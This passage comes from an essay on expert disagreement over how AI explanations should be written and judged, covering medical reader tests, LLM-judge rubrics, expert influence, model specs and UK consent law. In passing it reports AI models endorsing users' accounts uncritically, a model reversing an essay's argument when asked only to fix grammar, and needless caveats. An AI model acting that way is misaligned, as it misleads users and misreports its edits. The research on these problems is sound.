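| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prose | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Prose was the best kind of explanation on average, but the worst when the AI was wrong. It made people more inclined to follow the AI without helping them tell good advice from bad. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The differences between the four kinds should be treated with some caution, because they didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy, and the extra loss from prose compared with the bare prediction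 was only just significant (p = 0.035).

The value of prose depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the bare prediction, prose raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed constant, prose would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so average accuracy was higher with prose.

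But in average accuracy, a missed melanoma counts the same as a needless visit to the doctor. With the AI's help, accuracy rose by about 6 points overall and by about 11 points on harmless moles. Since harmless moles made up half of the photographs, accuracy on melanomas can have risen by only about one point. A dermatologist who cares mainly about missed cancers could see little benefit in the same results.

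In the second study, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. For each photograph, they typed in up to three possible diagnoses, from a much wider range of skin conditions. Without the AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone helped most (25.8 points) and prose least (17.7), although the difference could be due to chance. In the survey by Hou and Wang, clinicians had most often ranked prose first.

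Prose did better on another measure, the correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, which was 0.49 with prose and 0.08 without AI. But when the AI was wrong, prose made lay people's confidence a worse match for their accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resist bad advice, because wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time on their own have almost no accuracy to lose and can't drop 21 points as the lay people did. A comparison with 320 medical students is more convincing, because the students did the same task as the physicians and deferred to the AI more. Xu's account of the difference, quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, is that an expert can check an explanation against existing knowledge, while for a less experienced user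 "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence".

Physicians were also affected. When they saw the AI's prose before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points. This finding concerns when to explain, a question that experts in most studies of explanations had no chance to answer.

Explanations can help physicians. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks et al., 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments of patient cases. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 7.2% compared with the model's answer alone, and by 9.7% compared with a list of possible diagnoses. The skin study differed in format, task and model, and its prose explanations came from a model that is now several generations old. A reader test measures how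 well particular explanations work for particular readers, so developers need to repeat it when either changes.

### Readers who do worse

An explanation can also improve readers' average performance while making some of them perform worse. Nicolson and colleagues, at Oxford, asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head. The clinicians worked first alone, then with a model's estimates, and finally with both the estimates and explanations that matched parts of the image to images from the model's training. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates and to 14.3 with the explanations added, though the second improvement wasn't statistically significant.

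The individual results varied much more. With the explanations, two clinicians reduced their average error by 7.1 days, while four of the ten did worse, two of them by more than four days. One of those two wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Age, experience and prior opinions of AI didn't predict who would benefit. The only good predictor was whether the clinicians said afterwards that the explanations had helped, so in this case their opinions matched their performance.

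A larger study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a similar pattern. Adding explanations to an AI's predictions raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. But only 34 improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The explanations did not necessarily harm all 20. A person's score depends partly on luck and on which images come up, so some people would score lower the second time even if explanations helped everyone slightly. For two of the four Oxford clinicians who did worse, the change was only 0.4 and 1.2 days. The stages also came in a fixed order, so practice and fatigue could have affected the results. To find out whom an explanation harms, researchers would have to test the same people several times with and without it. If the harmed readers shared a trait the AI could detect, such as having no medical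 training, a spec could have the AI give them a different explanation. Nothing known in advance would have identified them in the Oxford study.

### Do lay readers notice what experts notice?

Many developers already ask users which answers they prefer. This measures what users like, though it can look like a reader test, and users may not see everything in an explanation.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who had posted about their troubles on Reddit. They distinguished between soothing a person, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the person's account of what happened or who was to blame. The model endorsed people's accounts more and offered fewer alternative views when told to act as a friend than when told to act as a therapist.

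Two clinically trained raters and 94 lay people then judged some of the replies. Both trained raters marked an endorsement in 30 cases, and a majority of the lay raters spotted it in 18 of them. The lay raters also rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Chi and colleagues conclude that evaluation by preference has a blind spot.

That is plausible, but the blind spot may not be specific to endorsement. Lay raters also missed a third of the cases in which the model offered another view. With only 30 endorsements, the true rate at which they detect endorsement could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The two trained raters also had trouble judging endorsement, with a weighted kappa of just 0.40. Nobody measured how the replies affected people, and agreeing may be the right response when a friend has treated someone badly. Lay readers missed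 something that trained raters saw, but finding out whether it harms the person who posted would require a test on people in distress.

Lay readers disagree with each other as well. Huang, Cecil and colleagues asked 191 people caring for children to judge GPT-4o's answers about common childhood infections (*Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*). The carers were most divided about empathy. Some valued it, while others called it "artificial" or "patronizing". The most common complaints in 415 negative comments were that an answer was too long (120 comments) and that it lacked detail (116).

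These complaints are less contradictory than they seem. Caregivers who asked for more detail often wanted something specific, such as when to see a doctor, where the information came from, or the reason for a recommendation. A short answer could include all three. Clinicians made similar, seemingly incompatible requests for brevity and more information. "How long should it be?" may be the wrong question for either group, because the length they accept depends on what purpose the words serve.

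The caregivers' responses offer more guidance on disclaimers than the sharp disagreement between psychiatrists A and C. Caregivers trusted an answer with a disclaimer more when the situation was risky, and less when it wasn't. This suggests using disclaimers only in risky situations, a norm neither psychiatrist proposed. However, the finding comes from parents asking about infections, and it measures their trust, not whether they acted wisely.

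What people say they want from an explanation can also differ from what pleases them. Before seeing any answers, the caregivers rated accuracy and credibility as most important. After they read the answers, their usefulness ratings best predicted their overall satisfaction. This may be partly because caregivers can judge whether advice seems useful but can't easily check whether it is accurate.

Experts and lay people also start with different ideas of what to check. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay people who had used such services and five language models wrote criteria for the same tasks. For advice on breakfast cereals, one dietitian required less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A lay person wanted every ingredient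 and nutrition fact listed. One model's criterion was "a detailed assessment" of the added sugars, which mostly repeats the question.

For advice on weight loss, a dietitian said answers should not recommend specific diets such as the ketogenic diet, while a lay person asked for examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods. An answer could meet both criteria, but checking only one would miss failures of the other. The three groups' criteria became more alike after they had seen sample answers, because everybody began to comment on those answers. A developer who wants the dietitian's knowledge should therefore ask for it before showing any output.

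### Experts still have to write the test

A comprehension test needs questions, and somebody has to decide what readers ought to understand. For Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ReLay*, 50 lay people read summaries of medical research. They understood more, and gave higher ratings, when a chatbot had answered their questions and written a summary for them than when they read one by the research's authors or editors. (The expert-written summaries always came first, so practice may explain some of the gain.)

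To make the test, three medical annotators each chose four questions from ten for each piece of research. Of the questions that either member of a pair chose, both chose 41%, compared with about 27% if they had chosen at random. They reached a consensus by discussion, but at first they agreed only modestly on what a reader should take away. If Dana thinks patients must know about a rare side effect and Fay doesn't, they will disagree again about whether to include a question on it, and that choice will determine whether the version of the answer with the longer list wins.

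Measuring decision accuracy avoids some of this problem when there is a correct answer, as with melanoma. But many explanations don't lead to a decision with a correct answer. A tenant who fully understands the law could reasonably fight an eviction or move out.

Other outcomes are too slow or too rare to measure. Explaining statins well is partly meant to prevent heart attacks, which may be years away. Suppose that one explanation leads 2 in 1,000 readers to ignore a dangerous symptom and another leads 1 in 1,000 to do so. A developer would need about 23,500 readers of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. A company with millions of users could find that many, but it would also have to learn what happened to them afterwards. Most developers will measure something quicker, such as whether readers can name the symptom, and assume that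 people who can name it will act on it.

### Two wordings of a risk

A reader test works well when experts agree on what a reader should understand and disagree only about how to get there. Suppose Dana and Eli both want patients to know how much a drug reduces their risk of a heart attack, but prefer different wordings:

- Dana's version: "Your risk of a heart attack in the next ten years is 6%. This drug lowers it by a third."
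- Eli's version: "Out of 100 people like you, 6 will have a heart attack in the next ten years. If all 100 take this drug, 4 will."

Both explanations contain the same information. Dana thinks hers is shorter and more natural, while Eli thinks patients will misread "a third" as a reduction of 33 percentage points. They agree on a test question: of 100 people like you who take the drug, how many avoid a heart attack because of it? The correct answer is 2.

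The developer randomly assigns 200 patients to each version. Suppose 70 of Dana's readers (35%) and 120 of Eli's (60%) answer correctly. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is then roughly 16 to 34 percentage points. Dana could still prefer her own wording, but she could no longer say that patients understand it as well.

The result of a test depends on which readers take it. Everyone in Chan and colleagues' final group had correctly answered a question about risk reduction before the study began, so testing these two wordings on them might have shown no difference. The developer should report results separately for people who struggle with numbers, in case the wording that works better on average is worse for them.

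The developer might also ask whether readers would take the drug. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), a study of how to order the parts of an explanation, is a good model. The researchers asked people whether they accepted a recommendation before testing their comprehension, so that the test questions couldn't influence the answer. They also didn't treat acceptance as proof of a better decision. If fewer of Eli's readers wanted the drug, that wouldn't mean his wording was worse, because they may have understood that the benefit was smaller than they had assumed.

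### A wish not to know

Suppose a woman with advanced cancer asks a chatbot to compare two treatments, and adds that she doesn't want to know how long she is likely to live. One treatment has worse side effects, and its main advantage is that patients live a few months longer on average. One oncologist would compare the side effects and leave survival out. Another would tell her that the comparison depends partly on something she has asked not to hear, and let her decide whether to hear it. A third would gently give her the survival figures, believing she can't make a sensible choice without them.

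A comprehension test would favour the third oncologist, because patients who have seen the figures will know more about the treatments. But using that test to settle the dispute assumes that the patient should have this knowledge even though she has declined it, which is what the oncologists disagree about. A measure of distress might favour the first oncologist, but using it would assume that avoiding distress matters most.

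Asking patients later whether they were glad to have heard the figures doesn't settle it either. Suppose 80 of 100 patients who heard the figures against their wishes said afterwards that they were glad. The third oncologist would point to the 80. The first would reply that the other 20 suffered what they had asked to avoid, and that being glad afterwards is not the same as having agreed. Researchers also couldn't run this experiment without overriding some patients' wishes.

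Tests could still narrow the disagreement. If many patients who say they don't want to know change their minds when someone asks again a week later, that is a reason to repeat the offer. If most patients take the offer itself as bad news, the second oncologist's compromise protects them less than it seems to. The oncologists could accept both findings and still disagree about how much weight to give her request.

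## How does one expert's style end up in a model?

The three oncologists may never agree, but a chatbot that gets the woman's question still has to reply. If nobody openly decides which oncologist it should follow, it may by default follow whichever one wrote the rubric or the sample answers.

An expert's style can enter a model through a rubric, sample answers, examples in a spec or an LLM judge's prompt, or a small set of training conversations. The developer usually wants the expert's knowledge but gets the expert's habits too.

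### One author's rubric

Suppose Fay is the only physician who writes the rubric for answers about statins. Most of her criteria are medical facts that any colleague would accept, but one, "lists no more than three side effects", is her own preference. Human raters who disliked that criterion might apply it loosely or complain about it, but an LLM judge will apply it as written. If training uses 5,000 prompts and the model writes eight answers to each, the judge applies Fay's preference 40,000 times.

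In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how much a rubric's content affects the grades given to the same reports. Their LLM judges graded reports on security weaknesses in invented cloud-computing systems, and a report had to meet every criterion to pass. The main judge passed 95.8% of the correct reports when it used six handwritten criteria per system, but 4.2% when it used twelve written by a language model. Every flawed report failed under both rubrics. Nearly all the generated criteria that correct reports failed required something the task did not, such as advice on fixing the weakness.

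Changing the judge made little difference. Three Claude models passed between 95.8% and 100% of correct reports with the handwritten rubric, and between 0% and 4.2% with the generated one. A model wrote the fussy rubric, but a human who thinks every report should end with advice could write one with the same effect.

Asgari and colleagues also tested summaries and answers to questions, which are closer to explanations. Using ten general criteria, the judge passed 41% of the responses that human annotators had judged faithful to their sources, compared with 81% when it gave a single overall verdict. About half of the faithful answers to questions failed a criterion against inferences that go beyond what the source directly supports. Explaining something usually takes a little inference, so one sentence in a cautious author's criteria could cause many good explanations to fail.

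Small preferences also add up when an answer has to meet every criterion. If ten criteria each wrongly fail 5% of good answers, independently, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good answers pass all ten. A weighted sum reduces this effect, because an answer that fails one criterion loses only that criterion's weight.

Asking a language model to review the rubric may just replace the author's taste with the model's. When Claude reviewed the handwritten security rubric, it added requirements such as advice on fixing the weakness, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%.

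In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, GPT-4.1 judged answers using expert rubrics. Its average kappa with experts was 0.605, about the same as the 0.589 between two experts. These figures measure only agreement on whether an answer meets a given criterion, so a developer can't use them to tell whether the criterion belongs in the rubric.

### Sample answers and small training sets

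Sample answers carry their authors' habits too, and a developer who needs more training data than the experts can supply may multiply those habits.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot that advises instructors on teaching. The team recruited 18 teaching experts, who typed their advice to a simulated instructor. They produced just over 130 dialogues, about seven each, and one expert said, "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks". This wasn't enough for training, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues that imitated the structure and tone of the experts' own, and fine-tuned the model on both sets. Nobody evaluated the synthetic dialogues directly, because there wasn't time.

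The experts contributed at their own pace, so those who wrote more may have had more influence. If one expert wrote 26 of the 130 dialogues and always began with a question, about 200 of the 1,000 synthetic dialogues might also begin with one.

Even fewer people shaped the evaluation. The team held three workshops, each with two experts, to revise criteria that the developers had drafted for an LLM judge. The experts found scoring whole conversations tedious, so the developers took over the scoring, believing they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria. Szymanski and colleagues didn't measure whether any one expert's style showed up in the finished chatbot.

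Models can learn one person's way of explaining. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), Chen, Hong and colleagues used two sets of sentence pairs, each labelled by the same four people, who also explained every label in writing. The researchers fine-tuned small models on hundreds of one person's labels and explanations, then used a classifier to predict whose work the models' output resembled.

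The table shows the average probability that the classifier gave to the right person for one of the models, Qwen3. Guessing would give 0.25.

| What the model had from the person | Does one sentence follow from the other? | How close are the two in meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 50 examples in the prompt | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 50 examples and a written profile | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuning on the person's work | 0.85 | 0.93 |

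Fine-tuning worked well on both tasks. Examples in a prompt worked nearly as well on one task but much less well on the other, so a developer can't assume that a prompt won't pass on someone's habits.

Those habits are hard to see in a single explanation. Chen and colleagues had a classifier identify which of the four people wrote a label and explanation. It was right 57% of the time from one example and 96% of the time from the average of 50. A developer who reads a few responses and notices nothing odd could still be training one person's habits into a model. But these were short explanations of sentence pairs, and each fine-tuned model learned from only one person. A commercial chatbot learns from many more people, who would dilute each other's influence.

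Copying someone's style is also harder than copying a rule. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) notes that a few examples are often not enough for a model to pick up an author's style, particularly in scientific writing, where formal conventions leave little room for variation. Five sample answers from one lawyer probably won't make a model write like that lawyer, but they could teach it to cite the statute first.

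### Swapping eight worked examples

Examples in a judge's prompt can change its verdicts even when all of them are correct. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked four language models to sort 231 requirements from the EU's AI Act and an American financial regulator's guidance. The models had to separate requirements that a fixed check can settle, such as whether a company keeps its logs for 24 months, from those that need judgment, such as whether a disclosure is adequate.

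The models often disagreed, so Rhodes gave them a more detailed rubric with a decision procedure, rules for borderline cases and worked examples. A second version differed only in its eight examples, which were equally correct. For requirements that the models had disagreed on before but now classified unanimously, the unanimous answer was right 57.7% of the time with the first set of examples and 75.9% with the second.

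The two percentages cover different requirements, because each version settled a different set of disputes. Rhodes's statistics are consistent with 41 right answers out of 71 for the first version and 44 out of 58 for the second, with 50 requirements appearing in both sets. Both versions may therefore have given identical answers on those 50, and the gap may come from the other 21 requirements that the first version settled, mostly wrongly. The significance test (p = 0.031) also appears to treat the two sets as separate samples, although they share most of their requirements.

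Neither result is impressive. A fixed check could settle 74.6% of the 71 requirements, so a program that always answered "a fixed check can settle this" would have done about as well as the better version. The answer key also came from a language model, and two of the four models tested, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024.

The task involved no explanations, so the 18-point gap is weak evidence of how much examples would matter in judging explanations. The experiment shows that a judge's verdicts can depend on which correct examples someone happened to choose. The problem might be worse for explanations, because one expert's examples are likely to share that expert's taste. If Fay supplies eight correct answers about statins and all are short, a judge could infer that good answers are short, and there would be no answer key to reveal the mistake.

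Leaving examples out isn't obviously better. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites research on essay scoring and instruction following in which representative examples tended to bring automated scores closer to human ones. In its own experiment, clarifying a rubric made LLM judges agree more with each other but no more with people. A developer choosing examples should therefore compare the judge's scores with people's, preferably those of people who didn't supply the examples.

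### When users start to write like the model

A model's default style can also spread to its users' writing. For *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style. All three models shifted each of the 13 features in the same direction. For example, first-person pronouns became rarer and words became longer. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but didn't alter their direction.

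*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding for 86 student essays from 2021. The students' own revisions were small and varied, while three AI models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in a common direction. In a separate experiment with 100 people, those who relied heavily on AI more often said the essay wasn't in their own voice. But participants chose how much to use AI, so the heavy users may have differed from the others to begin with.

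Evidence from outside experiments is weaker. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that the complexity of writing in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts varied less after ChatGPT's release, but other things also changed over those years. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) concludes that controlled studies only partly support the claim that AI makes writing more alike.

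These studies don't trace the shared style to particular experts. If three companies' models all change stories in the same way, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as similar training text and methods, than one company's rubric author. The studies are also about rewriting, not explanation, but they do suggest that a default style can reach many people and that users can't easily remove it by asking.

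### Why averaging doesn't solve the problem

The obvious remedy is to ask more experts and average their scores. Suppose expert A likes short answers that tell the user what to do, and expert B likes long answers that explore the options. They score one answer of each kind, and a blend of the two, from 1 to 5:

| | Short | Long | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Expert B | 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
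| Mean of A and B | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Mean of four experts like A and one like B | 4.2 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

With one expert of each kind, the blend wins, although it is neither expert's first choice. With four experts like A and one like B, the short answer wins easily. The answers and what each kind of expert prefers are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from whom the developer recruited.

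If a share p of the panel is like A, the short answer's mean is 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is higher than 3.5 when p is above 62.5%. The blend can therefore never win on a panel of three, because at least two experts will be alike. On a panel of five that splits three to two, the short answer's mean is 3.4, so the blend wins.

The blend may sometimes be the right choice. If the developer can't tell which kind of answer a user needs, a reply that both experts find acceptable might be better than one that either of them rates 1. But somebody should make and defend that argument, because the mean alone doesn't justify the choice, just as the psychiatrists' average score for disclaimers didn't represent what any of them thought.

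An average also gives more influence to people who use extreme scores. Suppose one expert scores a short answer 5 and a long one 1, while two others score the short answer 3 and the long one 4. The short answer has the higher average, 3.67 to 3, although two of the three experts prefer the long one.

Counting votes would fix that but lose other information. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* points out that a label based on the most common verdict ignores how divided the raters were, so a 3 to 2 vote produces the same label as a 5 to 0 vote. A model trained on such choices gets even less information. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that some annotators value detailed explanations and others don't, but the model receives only a signal of which response won. That signal doesn't show whether the long answer won on its merits or because the panel included more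 people like B.

The Decoder reports research suggesting that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, especially for capturing the full range of opinion. But a bigger panel helps only if the new members bring different views. Fifty physicians from the same hospital might just give a more precise estimate of what physicians there prefer.

### The case for a single arbiter

Given these problems, a developer might prefer to have one person decide. Hamel Husain, who has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations, recommends this in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (2024). He advises each company to find the expert whose judgment matters most, such as a psychologist for a mental health assistant or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. The expert passes or fails each output and writes a critique explaining why. The critiques become examples in the LLM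 judge's prompt. *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025), a later guide on Husain's website, calls this person a "benevolent dictator".

The main argument for using one expert rather than many is that the scores need to be consistent, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) explains in a summary of Husain's advice. A model that learns from both Dana and Fay gets contradictory lessons about side effects. But one person can be inconsistent too. Phillip Carter, the expert at the software company Honeycomb, said that reading the judge's critiques showed him he had judged some borderline cases inconsistently.

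A single arbiter is also faster than a panel, which would first have to settle its own disagreements. At Honeycomb, the judge's verdicts matched Carter's more than 90% of the time after three rounds of revision.

Responsibility is also clearer when one expert sets the rules. If users complain that answers about statins leave out side effects, the company knows whom to ask, and that person can give a reason or change the rule. A rule made by averaging a panel's views might not be one that anyone on the panel agrees with.

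Honeycomb was an easy case. Its AI turned plain-English requests into database queries, and another engineer could have confirmed a typical error, such as failing to group the results correctly. Husain writes that opinions will vary and that what matters is satisfying the principal expert. Relying on one expert's judgment is reasonable for a narrow tool whose users work much as the expert does, but much less so for a chatbot that explains cancer treatment to millions of people.

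Relying on one arbiter is fairly safe when other people can check the verdicts, the readers have similar needs, and the company can quickly reverse a mistake. It is also safer if the arbiter isn't the only contributor. An arbiter who has read Dana's, Eli's and Fay's reasons can still make a clear decision, and will know what they are giving up. Husain advises companies that rely on leaders in place of experts to check the leaders' assumptions regularly against user feedback, and it makes sense to check experts' assumptions the same way.

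A company can also end up with a single arbiter by accident. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a common arrangement in which a person corrects an LLM judge's scores and the corrections go back to the judge as examples. If the same employee makes all the corrections, the judge will gradually score more like that employee, even if nobody chose them to set the standard.

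High agreement between the judge and the arbiter can't reveal the problem, because a judge that reproduced all of Carter's quirks would have agreed with Carter 100% of the time.

### How to check for one expert's influence

The simplest check is to have outside experts, whose work the developer didn't use, score the model's answers. They shouldn't see the rubric first, since people who know or helped write a rubric may favour answers that follow it. If the contributing physicians like the new answers much more than the outside physicians do, the model may have learned the contributors' taste. The developer should look at each outsider's scores separately, because an average could again hide disagreement.

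A developer can check whether one expert's taste dominates by removing each expert's criteria in turn. Suppose five physicians, including Fay, each wrote eight criteria, and an LLM judge used all 40 to choose the better answer in each of 200 pairs. The developer removes Fay's criteria, recalculates the scores and counts how many of the 200 choices change, then does the same for each of the other physicians. If removing Fay's criteria changes 50 choices and removing anyone else's changes at most 12, Fay has far more influence than her colleagues.

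This takes almost no extra work, because the judge has already assessed every criterion. But it won't detect influence that came through sample answers. To detect that, the developer would have to train a small model without Fay's answers and compare its responses with those of a model trained on everyone's.

Great influence doesn't prove that Fay is wrong. She may be the only one who remembered to require a warning about a rare but dangerous muscle condition. Asgari and colleagues offer a way to tell the difference when an answer has to meet every criterion. If an answer fails three criteria, each receives a third of the responsibility, and if it fails only one, that criterion receives all of it. (This is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit among contributors.)

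Suppose 12 good answers fail only because of one of Fay's criteria, and 6 more fail because of that criterion and one other. The criterion then accounts for 12 + 6/2 = 15 wrongly failed answers. The developer can do the same calculation for bad answers to see how many the criterion correctly fails. Someone other than Fay should decide which answers are good.

Before deleting a criterion, it also helps to count the bad answers that only that criterion catches. When models reviewed the rubrics in Asgari and colleagues' experiments, they deleted 186 criteria. Of these, 78 had caught a flaw that no other criterion caught, and only 2 had contributed to failing a correct report. A developer who deletes unusual criteria because they look like personal quirks could likewise remove the only check for some flaws.

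If Fay wrote the whole rubric, removing her contributions would leave no rubric to compare with hers. The developer could instead ask Dana to write a rubric for the same task without seeing Fay's, and then read the pairs of answers that the two rubrics rank differently.

The developer can also vary the style while keeping the content fixed, for example by writing the same facts about statins in 80 words and in 160 and having the judge score both versions. If the judge consistently scores the shorter one higher, and Fay prefers it too but the other physicians don't, the judge has probably learned her preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models, which predict the response that people would choose, in this way. Features such as wordiness and vagueness had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to reward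 features that people mildly disliked.

Keeping the content fixed is hard, especially if an AI writes the second version. Abdulhai and colleagues asked a Claude model to correct only the grammar of a student essay on self-driving cars. The student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, and the model swapped the two. Software that measures text similarity might miss a reversal like that, so a person who knows the subject should compare the two versions before anyone scores them.

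## What should a specification say where experts disagree?

Some disputes remain after a developer has supplied the missing context, clarified the criterion and checked whether the dispute only reflects one author's taste. If the spec doesn't address them, the model will follow whatever habit it picked up in training.

Two of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed about whether an AI discussing someone's mental health must say that it is not a professional, and both had sensible reasons. A developer writing a norm on this point has at least seven options.

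### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI said in its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that it did this because more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

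Several of the core values in OpenAI's updated Model Spec affect explanations. According to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can take a side on contested questions when asked but should otherwise be objective.

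Care includes following relevant professional norms. That doesn't settle the dispute over disclaimers, because both psychiatrists were following professional norms as they understood them.

OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules. Some rules become unnecessary as models improve. For example, an older one told models to show their work before answering hard calculations, which OpenAI says they now learn to do in training. But a better model can't work out which of two defensible views of disclaimers is correct, and OpenAI argues that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make. With fewer written rules, more of a model's style will come from rubrics, sample answers and LLM judges, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

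The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He considers them similar in philosophy, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. His complaint is relevant here because any point on which experts disagree is a difficult case.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies more on character and judgment than on rules. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political and moral questions and keep its opinions to itself, but it should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Anthropic considers needless caveats a fault. It also lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, if there are no signs of risk. Psychiatrist A might accept that exception more easily than C.

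### A stress test of the 2025 spec

Gaps and conflicts in a spec can show up as differences between models. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps and conflicts in an earlier version of OpenAI's spec. They had language models write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two worthwhile values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph for a board meeting in 30 minutes, explaining without caveats that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve the company's IT costs. Following the instruction conflicts with giving the board a sound explanation.

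Twelve models from four companies answered each request. Claude 4 Opus then scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

The researchers then gave three LLM judges the full text of OpenAI's spec and asked whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. They were most interested in requests where all five models failed, because if very different answers all fail, the spec may not allow any good answer.

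| Requests | All five models failed |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 5.1% |

The last figure is 4.6 times the first. When the researchers instead sorted requests by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, the rate rose more than 13-fold, from 0.7% in the lowest range to 9.7% in the highest. The paper's headline figure of 5 to 13 times comes from these two comparisons.

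The ratios are large, but all five models passed or split on at least 90% of even the most disputed requests. The researchers also counted answers the judges called "ambiguous" as failures, so some failures aren't clear violations. A request that puts a lot of pressure on a model could cause both disagreement and failure without any fault in the spec. Zhang and colleagues read the failures and found contradictions between principles, so the method is useful for finding passages to examine. But the percentages don't measure how much of the spec is defective.

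The judges themselves often disagreed. Any two gave the same verdict about 70% of the time, and the kappa for all three was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to different readings of the same principles. The results depend heavily on how the verdicts are combined. In the highest range of disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7% of requests by majority vote, but on 49.4% if a single judge's objection was enough.

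Some answers that were very different from each other also passed. A developer might be happy with that if the spec deliberately leaves the choice open. But if nobody noticed the gap, the spec gives no help in deciding which answer is better.

### Four court cases on what patients should hear

British courts have faced a similar problem for decades, because judges have to decide what a doctor should have told a patient when expert witnesses disagree. Four cases from England and Scotland show how the courts' answer changed.

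In 1954 John Bolam broke both hip sockets during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctors hadn't given him a muscle relaxant or warned him about fractures, and medical opinion was divided on both points. The hospital won in *Bolam* (1957) after the judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, even if others would not.

*Bolitho* (1997) limited this deference. A two-year-old boy suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to attend to his breathing difficulties. Experts disagreed about whether she would have had to put a tube in his airway if she had come. The House of Lords held that a judge may reject an expert opinion that has no logical basis, for example because it ignores an obvious risk. The Lords expected this to happen rarely, and the hospital won again. The leading judgment expressly excluded what doctors should tell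 patients about risks, so it applies to explanations only by analogy.

*Montgomery* (2015) changed the law on what doctors must tell patients. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention the risk because she believed most women told about it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought wasn't in their interest. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

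The court's reason matters to anyone writing communication norms. The judges observed that under *Bolam*, doctors could differ in what they disclosed merely because they disagreed about how much respect patients deserved, which medical expertise doesn't settle. The court also accepted that patients can decline information, which supports the woman with advanced cancer who didn't want to hear how long she was likely to live.

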